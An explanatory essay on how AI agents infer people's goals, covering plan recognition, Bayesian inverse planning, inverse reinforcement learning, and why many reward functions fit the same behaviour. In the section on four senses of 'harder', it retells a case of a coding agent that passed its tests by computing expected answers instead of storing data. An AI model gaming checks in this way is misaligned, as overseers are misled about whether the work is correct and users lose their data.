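# How AI agents infer people's goals from behaviour, and why this is harder than carrying out the steps

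## Goals, steps and behaviour

Goal inference is the problem of working out what a person is trying to achieve from their actions, words and records. People do this with one another all the time, and computer scientists have tried to make machines do it since the 1970s. It has become a practical problem because people now trust AI agents, which are language-model systems that read files, run programs and use websites, with long tasks based on a short request. An agent has to find out what the person wants and carry out the steps, and it can do either one well but fail at the other.

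*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online checkout that keeps timing out. The user asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The agent writes a module that resends timed-out payments, as requested, but customers then find that they have paid twice. Most of the timed-out payments had gone through, and only the response had been lost. The evidence for this was already in the project's request logs, but nothing in the instruction pointed to them.

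The agent completed the step execution, the actions that the stated task required. It missed the higher-level goal, the purpose that the immediate task serves, which here was to collect the money for each order once. Asking the user about double charges might not have helped much, because the user had not thought about them. An agent could have inferred the missing requirement by combining the user's purpose with a fact in the logs. This situation seems common. In 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself, and the rest presumably had to come from the user.

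### Two directions of reasoning

The formal vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the person or machine can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions. A reward function represents a goal formally by assigning a number to how good each outcome or action is for the person. For someone comparing rents, the state might be the listings read so far and the money left in the budget, and opening another listing would be an action. The reward function would specify how much a lower rent matters relative to a shorter commute.

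In the forward problem, the reward function is known, and the task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. This is called planning, and carrying out steps is largely a case of it. The inverse problem is to find the reward function from the trajectories. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the observer's data as a fixed log of states, actions and next states, with no rewards. The observer might be an economist who watches workers choose between job offers, or an engineer who watches expert drivers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of computing a reward function that would explain such a log.

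According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), slight changes in the environment are likely to make a policy unusable if an observer has copied it without inferring the reward function, while the reward function itself carries over. For example, an assistant that has only copied a person's habit of searching one rental website is stuck when the site closes, but it could look elsewhere if it knew what the person wants in a flat.

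Steps can be deduced from a goal, but inferring a goal from steps requires assumptions that, however reasonable, do not come from the behaviour. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, illustrates this with a toy world of four purposes: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, while robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank. These steps follow logically from the purpose, but nothing about the purpose follows from seeing someone get a gun. If the observer assumes that the list of purposes is complete, they can conclude that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. If the person then goes to a bank, robbery still does not follow, because the person may be cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. To conclude that the person is robbing the bank, the observer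 must also assume that all the actions belong to one plan unless something rules this out.

### One action, several ends

Kautz's purposes are all on one level. Real ones stack up. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, take the case of someone who updates a spreadsheet to see whether a move is affordable and texts a partner about schools in another city. Both actions belong to one activity, planning a relocation, and the relocation may in turn serve a longer pursuit, such as building a stable home for a growing family. The links run many to many: one action can contribute to several activities, and one activity can support several pursuits. (Their system, Tempo, sorts behaviour into four such levels.)

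Higher-level goals matter because they change what counts as help. An assistant that sees only the immediate task might offer better filters for apartment listings. If it knew about the family, it could suggest suitable school districts or connect the move to an effort to reduce money worries. But higher-level goals are harder to infer from behaviour. The same spreadsheet and texts could come from someone who wants to leave a community where they no longer belong, and Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data or better models cannot always resolve the ambiguity.

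"What the person wants" is ambiguous in another way. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could aim at, including the person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, and the person's interests.

The familiar gap is between what a person asks for and what they intend. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) includes a test case in which a user asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Silencing every call follows the instruction, but the user may well want emergency contacts to get through. In another case, the user wants to free up space by deleting old documents. Deleting the largest old files frees the most space but may destroy the only copy of someone's work.

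People's intentions can also differ from their interests, since people sometimes intend things that are bad for them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. Behaviour is no more reliable as a guide to people's interests. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it.

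A reward function that explains someone's clicks seems to describe their revealed preferences, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classes a standard form of IRL that way. Methods that try to remove the effects of a person's cognitive biases come closer to informed preferences. A reward function could encode any of Gabriel's targets with minor changes, so the designer has to choose among them. The choice also affects how hard the inference is, because an agent can read an instruction from the screen, while a person's interests may be unclear even to that person.

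### From behaviour to probabilities

Since behaviour rarely proves a goal, most modern methods assign probabilities to goals. The tool is Bayes' rule. For a candidate goal g and a trajectory with states s₁ to sₙ and actions a₁ to aₙ, it gives

P(g | trajectory) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

The left side is the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the behaviour. P(g), the prior, is the goal's probability beforehand, which is low for bank robbery because few people who enter a bank intend to rob it. Each remaining factor is the probability that a person with goal g would take that action in that state. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; to get probabilities, the observer divides the right side by its total over all candidate goals. The formula assumes that the goal stays the same throughout and that each choice depends only on the goal and the current state. It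 leaves out the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes, because these are the same for every goal and so cancel. A request counts as one more piece of behaviour, with a factor for the probability that a person with goal g would word it that way.

Bayes' rule needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule, which borrows its form from statistical physics:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q_g(s, a))

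Here Q_g(s, a) is the total reward that a person with goal g can expect from taking action a in state s and then continuing towards the goal. The exponential function, exp, turns any value into a positive number and widens the gaps between good and bad actions. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. Researchers call someone who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational. The rule allows for mistakes, which matters because an observer who assumed that people never err would give the true goal zero probability after a single mistake, and no later evidence could raise it.

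Putting the two formulas together gives inverse planning: the observer asks which goal would have made a planner act as the person did.

There are two quite different stories about why people would choose like this. Economists suppose that a person always takes the best option, but that passing influences invisible to the observer shift the value of each option from moment to moment. Machine-learning researchers suppose that the person chooses at random to some degree, as if variety in choice carried a reward of its own. Kang proves that, with suitable settings, the two accounts produce the same choice probabilities, so that no log of states and actions could tell them apart. (Kang's notation differs from the one here: β there is the discount on later rewards, and the scale of the choice rule is fixed at 1.)

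### Four senses of "harder"

Whether inferring a goal is harder than carrying out the steps depends on what "harder" means. The word can mean at least four things here, and evidence that inference is harder in one sense is not necessarily evidence that it is harder in another.

Observed behaviour may fit more than one goal. A goal is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Ambiguity is much less of a problem when carrying out a stated task, because the task usually has many acceptable solutions and the agent needs only one, whereas an observer who finds many goals that fit the behaviour still doesn't know which one the person has. This ambiguity can be harmless, though. If nearly everyone who behaves in a certain way wants the same thing, the agent's prior will usually favour the right goal. If the possible goals call for the same help, the agent doesn't need to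 choose between them.

A second possible reason is that inferring a goal takes more computation. The Boltzmann rule needs the value of every action under every candidate goal, which means solving the forward problem for each goal. With a thousand candidates, the observer has to solve a thousand planning problems, while the person had to solve one. The list of candidates can also be infinite. Kautz restricted the theory to types of plan that a designer had listed in advance, because chaining actions freely would produce infinitely many. But this argument applies only to observers that reason by simulating a planner. A system that has learned from many similar cases might guess the goal without planning anything.

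Steps are also easier to check than goals, because a program can often test for a requirement once someone has written it down, but nobody writes a test for a requirement that nobody has thought of. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database roughly six times faster, and the result passed its tests even though it had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the new code calculated the expected answers instead of looking them up. Lorica blames written requirements that never mentioned storing whatever users supplied, and test data that did not resemble real data. This is not obviously a failure to read intent, since everyone knows what a database is for. It would be as fair to call it bad execution that a weak test let through, in which case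 checking is a problem for steps as well.

Finally, agents may score lower when they have to infer what is wanted. Liu and colleagues ran the same 64 software and research tasks with complete instructions and with partial ones, keeping the missing requirements discoverable in the project files. Eight frontier models met every requirement in 61% to 83% of tasks with complete instructions, but in 3% to 28% on their first attempts with partial ones. The workspace and the checks were identical, so the drop is hard to attribute to weak coding. Part of it, however, reflects poor searching of the files, which is a different skill from understanding a person. In *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants over long workflows, agents similarly often gave a plausible answer to the visible request but left unstated preferences unmet until the user spelled them out.

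The best of 16 models in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's study passed only 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Because they had kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, this figure does not measure how often agents misread ordinary requests. A low score may also reflect how developers have trained current models more than how hard the problem is.

### Origins

The earliest work was called plan recognition. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how human observers infer an actor's goal and organise the actions into a plan. Israel and Sidner (1981), in *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans*, studied conversation, where a speaker may just state a goal and expect a response that meets it, much as someone typing a request to an agent does today. By the end of the 1980s there were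 programs for story understanding, dialogue and computer interfaces, most of them specific to one domain. Kautz wanted a general logical theory, while Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *Probabilistic Abduction for Plan Recognition*, used probability to find the most likely plan. Meanwhile, economists had been estimating people's rewards from records of their choices, largely in a separate literature. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, framed the question in terms of reinforcement learning, and Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even so, they found that a large set of reward functions made the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy.

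## Recovering a reward function from demonstrations

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm starts from a model of the environment and a record of someone acting in it. The model lists the states, the available actions and the probability of each next state after each action. The record is a set of trajectories from a person researchers usually call the expert, even when that person has no special expertise. The algorithm outputs a reward function, or the weights that define one. Because many reward functions fit any record, each algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. The algorithms differ mostly in that rule and in how they treat the expert's mistakes.

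A commuter can drive to work on a toll road in 20 minutes or on a free road in 40. The commuter pays the toll on 73 days out of 100 when it is $4, and on 50 days out of 100 when it is $6. An observer wants to know how much this person cares about time and about money.

### Assuming that the expert is optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from what it means for a policy to be optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state. The expert's action a* in state s is then optimal if no other action leads to better states on average:

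Σ P(s′ | s, a*) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) for every other action a

The sums run over the possible next states s′. V(s′) is the total reward the expert can expect from s′ onwards, with a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. For a fixed policy, V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where R is the list of rewards, P* is the table of transition probabilities under the expert's actions and I is the identity matrix. V is linear in the rewards, so the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each rejected action in each state, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them.

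To get a more useful answer, Ng and Russell chose the reward function that maximises the total margin by which the expert's actions beat the next best ones, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. The penalty favours simple explanations in which most states carry no reward. A standard linear-programming solver can do the calculation. Maximising the margin is a heuristic, though, and it can exaggerate weak preferences, so someone who only slightly preferred the toll road would appear to prefer it strongly.

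The commuter's choices also violate the assumption of optimality. Using both roads under the same conditions is optimal only if the roads are equally good. The $4 days would then imply that 20 minutes are worth exactly $4, and the $6 days would imply that they are worth exactly $6. Both can be true only if the commuter cares about neither time nor money.

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked for less. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s). In driving, the features φ might record the current lane and whether the car has just hit another. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals that it accumulates on average:

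μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π), where w is the vector of reward weights and μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's too, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The observer can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing the weights.

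The algorithm averages the features over the demonstrations and starts a list of policies with an arbitrary one. It finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin, then finds the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It repeats these two steps until the margin falls below ε. The designer can then pick a policy from the list by inspection or make a random mixture of them that matches the expert.

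Abbeel and Ng tried this in a highway driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced every style. The weights mostly made sense. For example, the nasty style produced a positive weight on collisions. But the weight on collisions was also slightly positive for a style in which the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, even though the crashes were only a side effect. This can happen because the method guarantees only performance.

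### The maximum-entropy model

Many mixtures of policies can match the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Entropy is the measure of that spread. When actions have predictable results, the distribution is

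P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f holds the path's feature totals, θ holds the weights, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths. A path's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so equally good paths are equally likely. This is the Boltzmann rule applied to paths instead of single actions, with β fixed at 1.

For the commuter, let w_time be the cost of a minute and w_money the cost of a dollar. The toll road saves 20 minutes, so the logarithm of the odds of choosing it gives one equation for each toll:

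- At $4: 20·w_time − 4·w_money = log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1
- At $6: 20·w_time − 6·w_money = log(0.50 / 0.50) = 0

Subtracting gives w_money = 0.5, and then w_time = 0.15. A minute is worth 30 cents to this commuter, or $18 an hour. The $4 days alone would not have settled it, since weights of 0.05 on time and zero on money fit them just as well. The variation in the toll is what separates time from money. (The size of the weights depends on having set β to 1, but their ratio does not.)

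With more features and longer paths, a program has to search for the weights. It looks for those that give the observed paths the highest probability, which is to say the highest likelihood. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust θ, has a simple form:

gradient = observed feature totals − expected feature totals

Suppose the program starts with zero weights, so the model predicts an even split between the roads. Over the 200 days, the predicted averages are 30 minutes and $2.50 a trip, while the commuter averaged 27.7 minutes and $2.96. The first adjustment correctly penalizes time, but it also rewards spending money, because the commuter spent more than the model predicted. As the penalty on time grows, the model starts to predict too many toll trips, and later adjustments penalize spending as well. The likelihood here has a single peak, so the search cannot get stuck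 at a wrong answer.

Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination to calculate the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to calculate the expected use of each road. This avoided listing every path, which would be infeasible in a real road network because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

Working with whole paths also avoids giving equally good routes different probabilities because of where they branch. For example, three routes might be equally good, with two sharing their first turn. A model that applies the Boltzmann rule at each junction, scoring each turn by the best route beyond it, gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

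The 2008 method is only approximate in environments where actions have random results. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is biased towards risk-seeking there, because it counts the environment's randomness as part of the entropy. Ziebart and others fixed this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the person's choices.

### The taxi experiment

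Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states. Twenty-two features described each path by its road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns. They discarded trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, then fitted the weights on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403 trips.

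| Method | Average share of route distance matched | Trips matched on at least 90% of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann rule at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

At the time, the researchers believed this was the largest IRL problem anyone had studied. The improvement over predicting the fastest route was about six percentage points of distance, and the improvement over the junction-by-junction model was much smaller. In this test the models also received the start and destination of every trip, so they had to infer only how drivers trade off kinds of road, not where they were going or why.

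The method has since been applied on a much larger scale. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 study of Google Maps, which fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

### A distribution over reward functions

A single set of weights doesn't show how uncertain the observer should be. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. It uses Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann model of choice, as in inverse planning, but the candidates are reward functions in general.

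Suppose the observer assumes the commuter either has the weights found above or is more patient, with w_time = 0.10. At a $4 toll, the more patient commuter would take the toll road half the time. If the two are equally likely beforehand and the commuter takes the toll road on two of the first three days, the odds favour the less patient commuter by only 1.15 to 1. After 73 toll trips in 100 days, they are about 59,000 to 1. An assistant could use these odds to decide whether it knows enough to act.

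With continuous weights there are infinitely many candidates, so the algorithm samples them. It takes a random walk through possible reward functions, visiting each region in proportion to its probability. The prior helps choose among the candidates, as the margin did for Ng and Russell. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell's margin method corresponds to finding the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero.

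### The same model in economics

The commuter's two equations are a small case of the logit model from economics, which McFadden developed in 1973 for one-off choices. Rust extended it in 1987 to sequences of choices, where each decision affects later options, and the resulting field is called dynamic discrete choice. Kang proves that the field's standard model gives the same choice probabilities as maximum-entropy IRL. Rawat and Rust show that the fitting is also the same, since maximising the likelihood in either field means closing the gap between observed and expected feature totals.

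IRL researchers mostly infer rewards to train a machine to act, whereas economists infer preferences to predict what people would do under an untried policy. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. The study found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off while increasing revenue from cars and reducing emissions.

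To choose among reward functions that fit the same behaviour, economists often fix the reward of one action in advance. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust also cover, did this for people reading serialised fiction. After each episode, a reader either continues or leaves, and the researchers set the reward for leaving at zero. They then used neural networks and the text of the episodes to estimate the reward for continuing. The results suggested charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free, so that readers don't give up before they reach the good ones.

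### Copying the behaviour or recovering the reward

Imitation learning skips the reward function and directly learns which action the expert takes in each state. This may be enough if the machine will face the same situations as the expert and has plenty of demonstrations.

When demonstrations are scarce, inferring a reward function can work better than copying the expert's actions, even if the environment stays the same. Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches on a 128 by 128 grid, where the reward depended only on which of 64 regions the machine was in. Their IRL algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that repeated the expert's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more, because it had to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells, while the IRL algorithm had only 64 weights to find. The comparison favoured IRL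 because the true reward had this simple form.

The difference matters more when circumstances change. If traffic reduces the toll road's advantage to 10 minutes, a copy of the commuter's habits still predicts a 73% chance of paying the $4 toll, while the weights predict 38%. The weights can also rank options the commuter has never tried. For example, a train that takes 25 minutes and costs $2 would rank above both roads. But the method can only infer preferences about features the designer has included, so weights on time and money would not show that the commuter may need the car to carry tools. The method also doesn't identify the higher-level goal, which might be to reach a nursery before it closes.

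Some experimental evidence suggests that recovered rewards carry over to new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A policy from an imitation method failed completely, but the robot learned a new way to crawl using a reward function from a related IRL method. In the fiction study, a model fitted to readers in the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

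A reward function that fits the demonstrations may not predict behaviour in a new environment. For example, an observer could set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the expert chooses it. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward function fits the observed behaviour perfectly but is just the copied policy in another form, so its predictions can fail in the same way.

### Costs in computation and data

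Most of these algorithms solve the forward problem inside a loop. Abbeel and Ng solved it 30 times for each driving style, once per iteration. The maximum-entropy method makes a backward and a forward pass each time it adjusts the weights. Standard Bayesian IRL plans again at every step of its random walk. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims to avoid this repeated planning by sampling the values of actions instead of the rewards, since calculating rewards from values takes much less computation than the reverse.

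Even an observer that fits a full model of choice need not solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function. In 1993 the economists Hotz and Miller estimated the choice probabilities directly from the data and used them to calculate the long-run feature totals. With K features, their method solves K + 1 systems of linear equations once at the start, but loses some precision. Rawat and Rust also mention a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop and has run up to a thousand times faster.

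Whether inference needs more data is a separate matter, which Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, studied for environments with finitely many states and actions and an expert who acts optimally. Since a reward of zero always fits, they did not count finding one suitable reward function as success. They required the algorithm to recover the whole set of reward functions under which the expert is optimal. A formula generates that set:

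r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a) · [1 if the expert never takes a in s, otherwise 0]

V can be any assignment of values to states, and A any set of non-negative penalties for the actions that the expert avoids. Both can also vary with the time step, which the formula omits. The only unknowns are the probabilities of the next states and which actions the expert takes. The algorithm estimates both by counting, then lowers the reward wherever data are scarce. It succeeds if, for every V and A under consideration, the estimated reward never exceeds the true one and a chosen policy's value differs by at most ε between the two rewards.

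Zhao and colleagues prove that on the order of H³ · S · log N / ε² full trajectories from the expert are enough, where H is the length of a trajectory and S the number of states. Apart from log N, this resembles the known requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning from a fixed log. The log N factor reflects how many combinations of V and A the estimate must cover at once. It is at most about 7 for a list of a thousand, but for the entire set it can grow in proportion to the number of states. Some of that growth is unavoidable, because they also prove that in the worst case any algorithm that recovers the entire set needs an extra factor of about S or the number of actions, whichever is smaller.

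On this basis, Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning "in a certain sense". That seems right for their definition of success, but the definition leaves out the most important part of the problem for an assistant, which is estimating the particular V and A of the person being helped. The algorithm does not estimate them, so an assistant would still have to pick one reward function from the set before it could plan, and more demonstrations in the same environment would not identify the right one.

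## Why many goals fit the same behaviour

More demonstrations in the same environment may never show which reward function a person has. Even if an observer has unlimited data, knows exactly what each action leads to and has the correct model of how the person chooses, more than one reward function will always fit the person's behaviour. Researchers call the set of all reward functions that fit the "feasible reward set".

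If the person always acts optimally, some of the reward functions that fit their behaviour are absurd. A reward of zero everywhere fits because it makes every policy optimal. So does a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Multiplying a reward function that fits by any positive number gives one that also fits, since the ranking of policies stays the same.

A Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour reveals more about their reward. If the reward were zero everywhere, they would choose at random, so any steady preference rules out a zero reward. Larger rewards would also make them err less often, so an observer who knows β can infer the reward's scale from how often they err.

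### Potential shaping

One family of changes survives even when the observer knows β. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 under the name of potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As before, s′ is the next state and γ the discount. Φ works like a loan. The person receives γΦ(s′) on entering a state and repays Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, which is the same amount after discounting. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the added terms are

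[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), so every plan that starts in s₀ loses the same amount and the best plan remains the best. The action probabilities under the Boltzmann rule don't change either. The value of every action in state s shifts by −Φ(s), so each exponential gains the same factor, which cancels when the observer divides by the total.

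### A numerical example

A parent at home can take the bus to a nursery, cycle there or stay in. At the nursery, the parent can only collect the child, which ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The pick-up reward in the table values collecting the child and penalises the effort of cycling. The journey reward is the pick-up reward plus potential shaping, with Φ = 10 at the nursery and zero elsewhere.

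| | Pick-up reward | Journey reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the bus | 0 | 9 |
| Cycling | −3 | 6 |
| Staying in | 0 | 0 |
| Collecting the child | 10 | 0 |
| **Total from taking the bus** | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| **Total from cycling** | −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| **Total from taking the bus after a diversion** | 0 | 9 |

With β = 1/3, a parent with either reward takes the bus on 70.5% of days, cycles on 26% and stays in on 3.5%, so observing any number of ordinary days would not reveal which reward the parent has.

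Then the bus company diverts the route away from the nursery. The bus is now worthless under the pick-up reward and cycling is best, but the bus is still best under the journey reward. An assistant that had settled on the journey reward would therefore send the parent on a bus that no longer goes to the nursery.

The failure depends on a detail. I attached the 9 to riding the bus.

If the 9 had been assigned to arriving at the nursery instead, the diversion would have removed it, and cycling would have been the best choice. Potential shaping that tracks where the person actually ends up preserves the best policy in every environment with the same discount. But we cannot tell from the old data whether the 9 belongs to riding or to arriving, because every ride ended at the nursery.

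Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For any actions whose results differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still give those actions whatever expected rewards we choose in the new environment. The proof needs rewards that can depend on the next state, as they do in the shaping formula.

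### How large the feasible set is

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set for a person who follows the maximum-entropy model. If π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, every reward function that fits has the form

r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function, and v turns out to be the person's value function under it. Setting v to zero merely restates the policy as a reward.

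Counting unknowns also shows that many sets of rewards fit the same behaviour. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the data supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards. According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar established essentially the same result in 2002.

More goals fit the behaviour of a person who never makes mistakes. If the parent never cycled, the observer could not tell whether cycling was slightly worse than the bus or far worse. Occasional mistakes reveal how strong a preference is, provided that the observer has the right model of how the person makes mistakes.

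Comparisons can reveal more than actions can. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person compares short fragments of behaviour, with Boltzmann errors, unlimited data determine the reward of every possible transition. The person can also compare a single step with no step. For example, asking the parent to compare just the bus ride with no ride would distinguish a reward of 9 from a reward of 0. Comparisons of whole trajectories leave some potential shaping undetected.

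A known deadline can also help an observer infer a person's goals. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks with a fixed number of steps, predictable results and an unchanging reward. On the final step, the person's choice depends only on the immediate reward, while one step earlier it also depends on what comes next. An observer who sees how choices change as time runs out can therefore separate immediate rewards from later ones.

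This works, up to a constant, if the person can reach every state and the possible routes are varied enough. It fails if the states fall into groups that the person must visit in strict rotation. If someone is always at home on even steps and out on odd ones, the observer could add to the rewards at home and subtract a matching amount from the rewards outside without changing any of the person's choices. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to actions with random results.

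### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred goal will be used. Skalse and colleagues compare the reward functions that a kind of data cannot rule out with those that would work equally well for the task. Most kinds of data are good enough if an agent only has to act optimally in the environment where the observer collected the data. For example, an assistant that buys the parent's bus tickets on the usual route doesn't need to know which reward function is correct.

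Error-free comparisons are an exception. They show which of two outcomes a person prefers but not how strongly, and an agent may need to know the strength of that preference when its actions have uncertain results.

AI agents will often fall outside the harmless case, even if nothing in the world changes, because they can do things that the person could not. An assistant might ask a neighbour to collect the child. This fully satisfies the pick-up reward but earns nothing under the journey reward, and the parent's past trips contain no evidence about that option.

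### Means and ends

The journey reward assigns value to a means as if it were an end. An observer can do the same with any goal by moving the reward from the goal to a step that leads towards it. The new reward predicts the same actions until the step no longer leads towards the goal, or until the person can reach the goal without it.

Higher-level goals have the same problem. The person comparing rents in another city may want the move for its own sake, or only to get a stable family home. These goals would lead to different choices if a larger flat came up nearby. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an even simpler example, in which a person who goes from A to B may like B or dislike A.

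The theorems leave out prior knowledge, which settles some of these cases. Few parents take the bus to a nursery because they enjoy the ride, so a sensible prior would make a reward for the journey itself very unlikely. A prior would help less with the person comparing rents, because both explanations are common.

Partly confusing a means with an end can also do damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an example in which mixing the two even slightly leads an agent to perform very badly by the person's true reward. A circular bus route shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent correctly gives the pick-up 10 but adds 1.5 for every ride. Riding once and collecting the child is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5, while riding in circles for ever is worth 1.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 15. The agent never collects the child. (Potential shaping would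 not cause this, because the charge on leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it.)

### Watching people in different environments

The diversion that made the journey reward dangerous would also let an observer detect it. If the parent knows about the diversion and has the pick-up reward, the bus's advantage over staying in falls from 9 to 0. The diversion removes only the pick-up, which would have come one step later, so the pick-up must be worth 9 / 0.9 = 10. The observer can then work out everything except an amount common to all three choices at home, which never affects what the parent does.

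Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the person has the same reward in both and the environments differ sufficiently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are not enough. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and a different potential in the second can produce the same altered reward. For example, the observer would learn nothing if a new company ran buses on the old route. Environments that differ only slightly also cause practical problems, because small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the reward.

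Comparing two people who share a reward but differ in patience can also help tell possible rewards apart. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also covers this case. If another parent's discount were 0.5, the bus would be worth 5 under the pick-up reward but still 9 under the journey reward. However, it is hard to know whether two people want the same thing.

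Observers who can choose the environment need fewer demonstrations. The algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. In simulations, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

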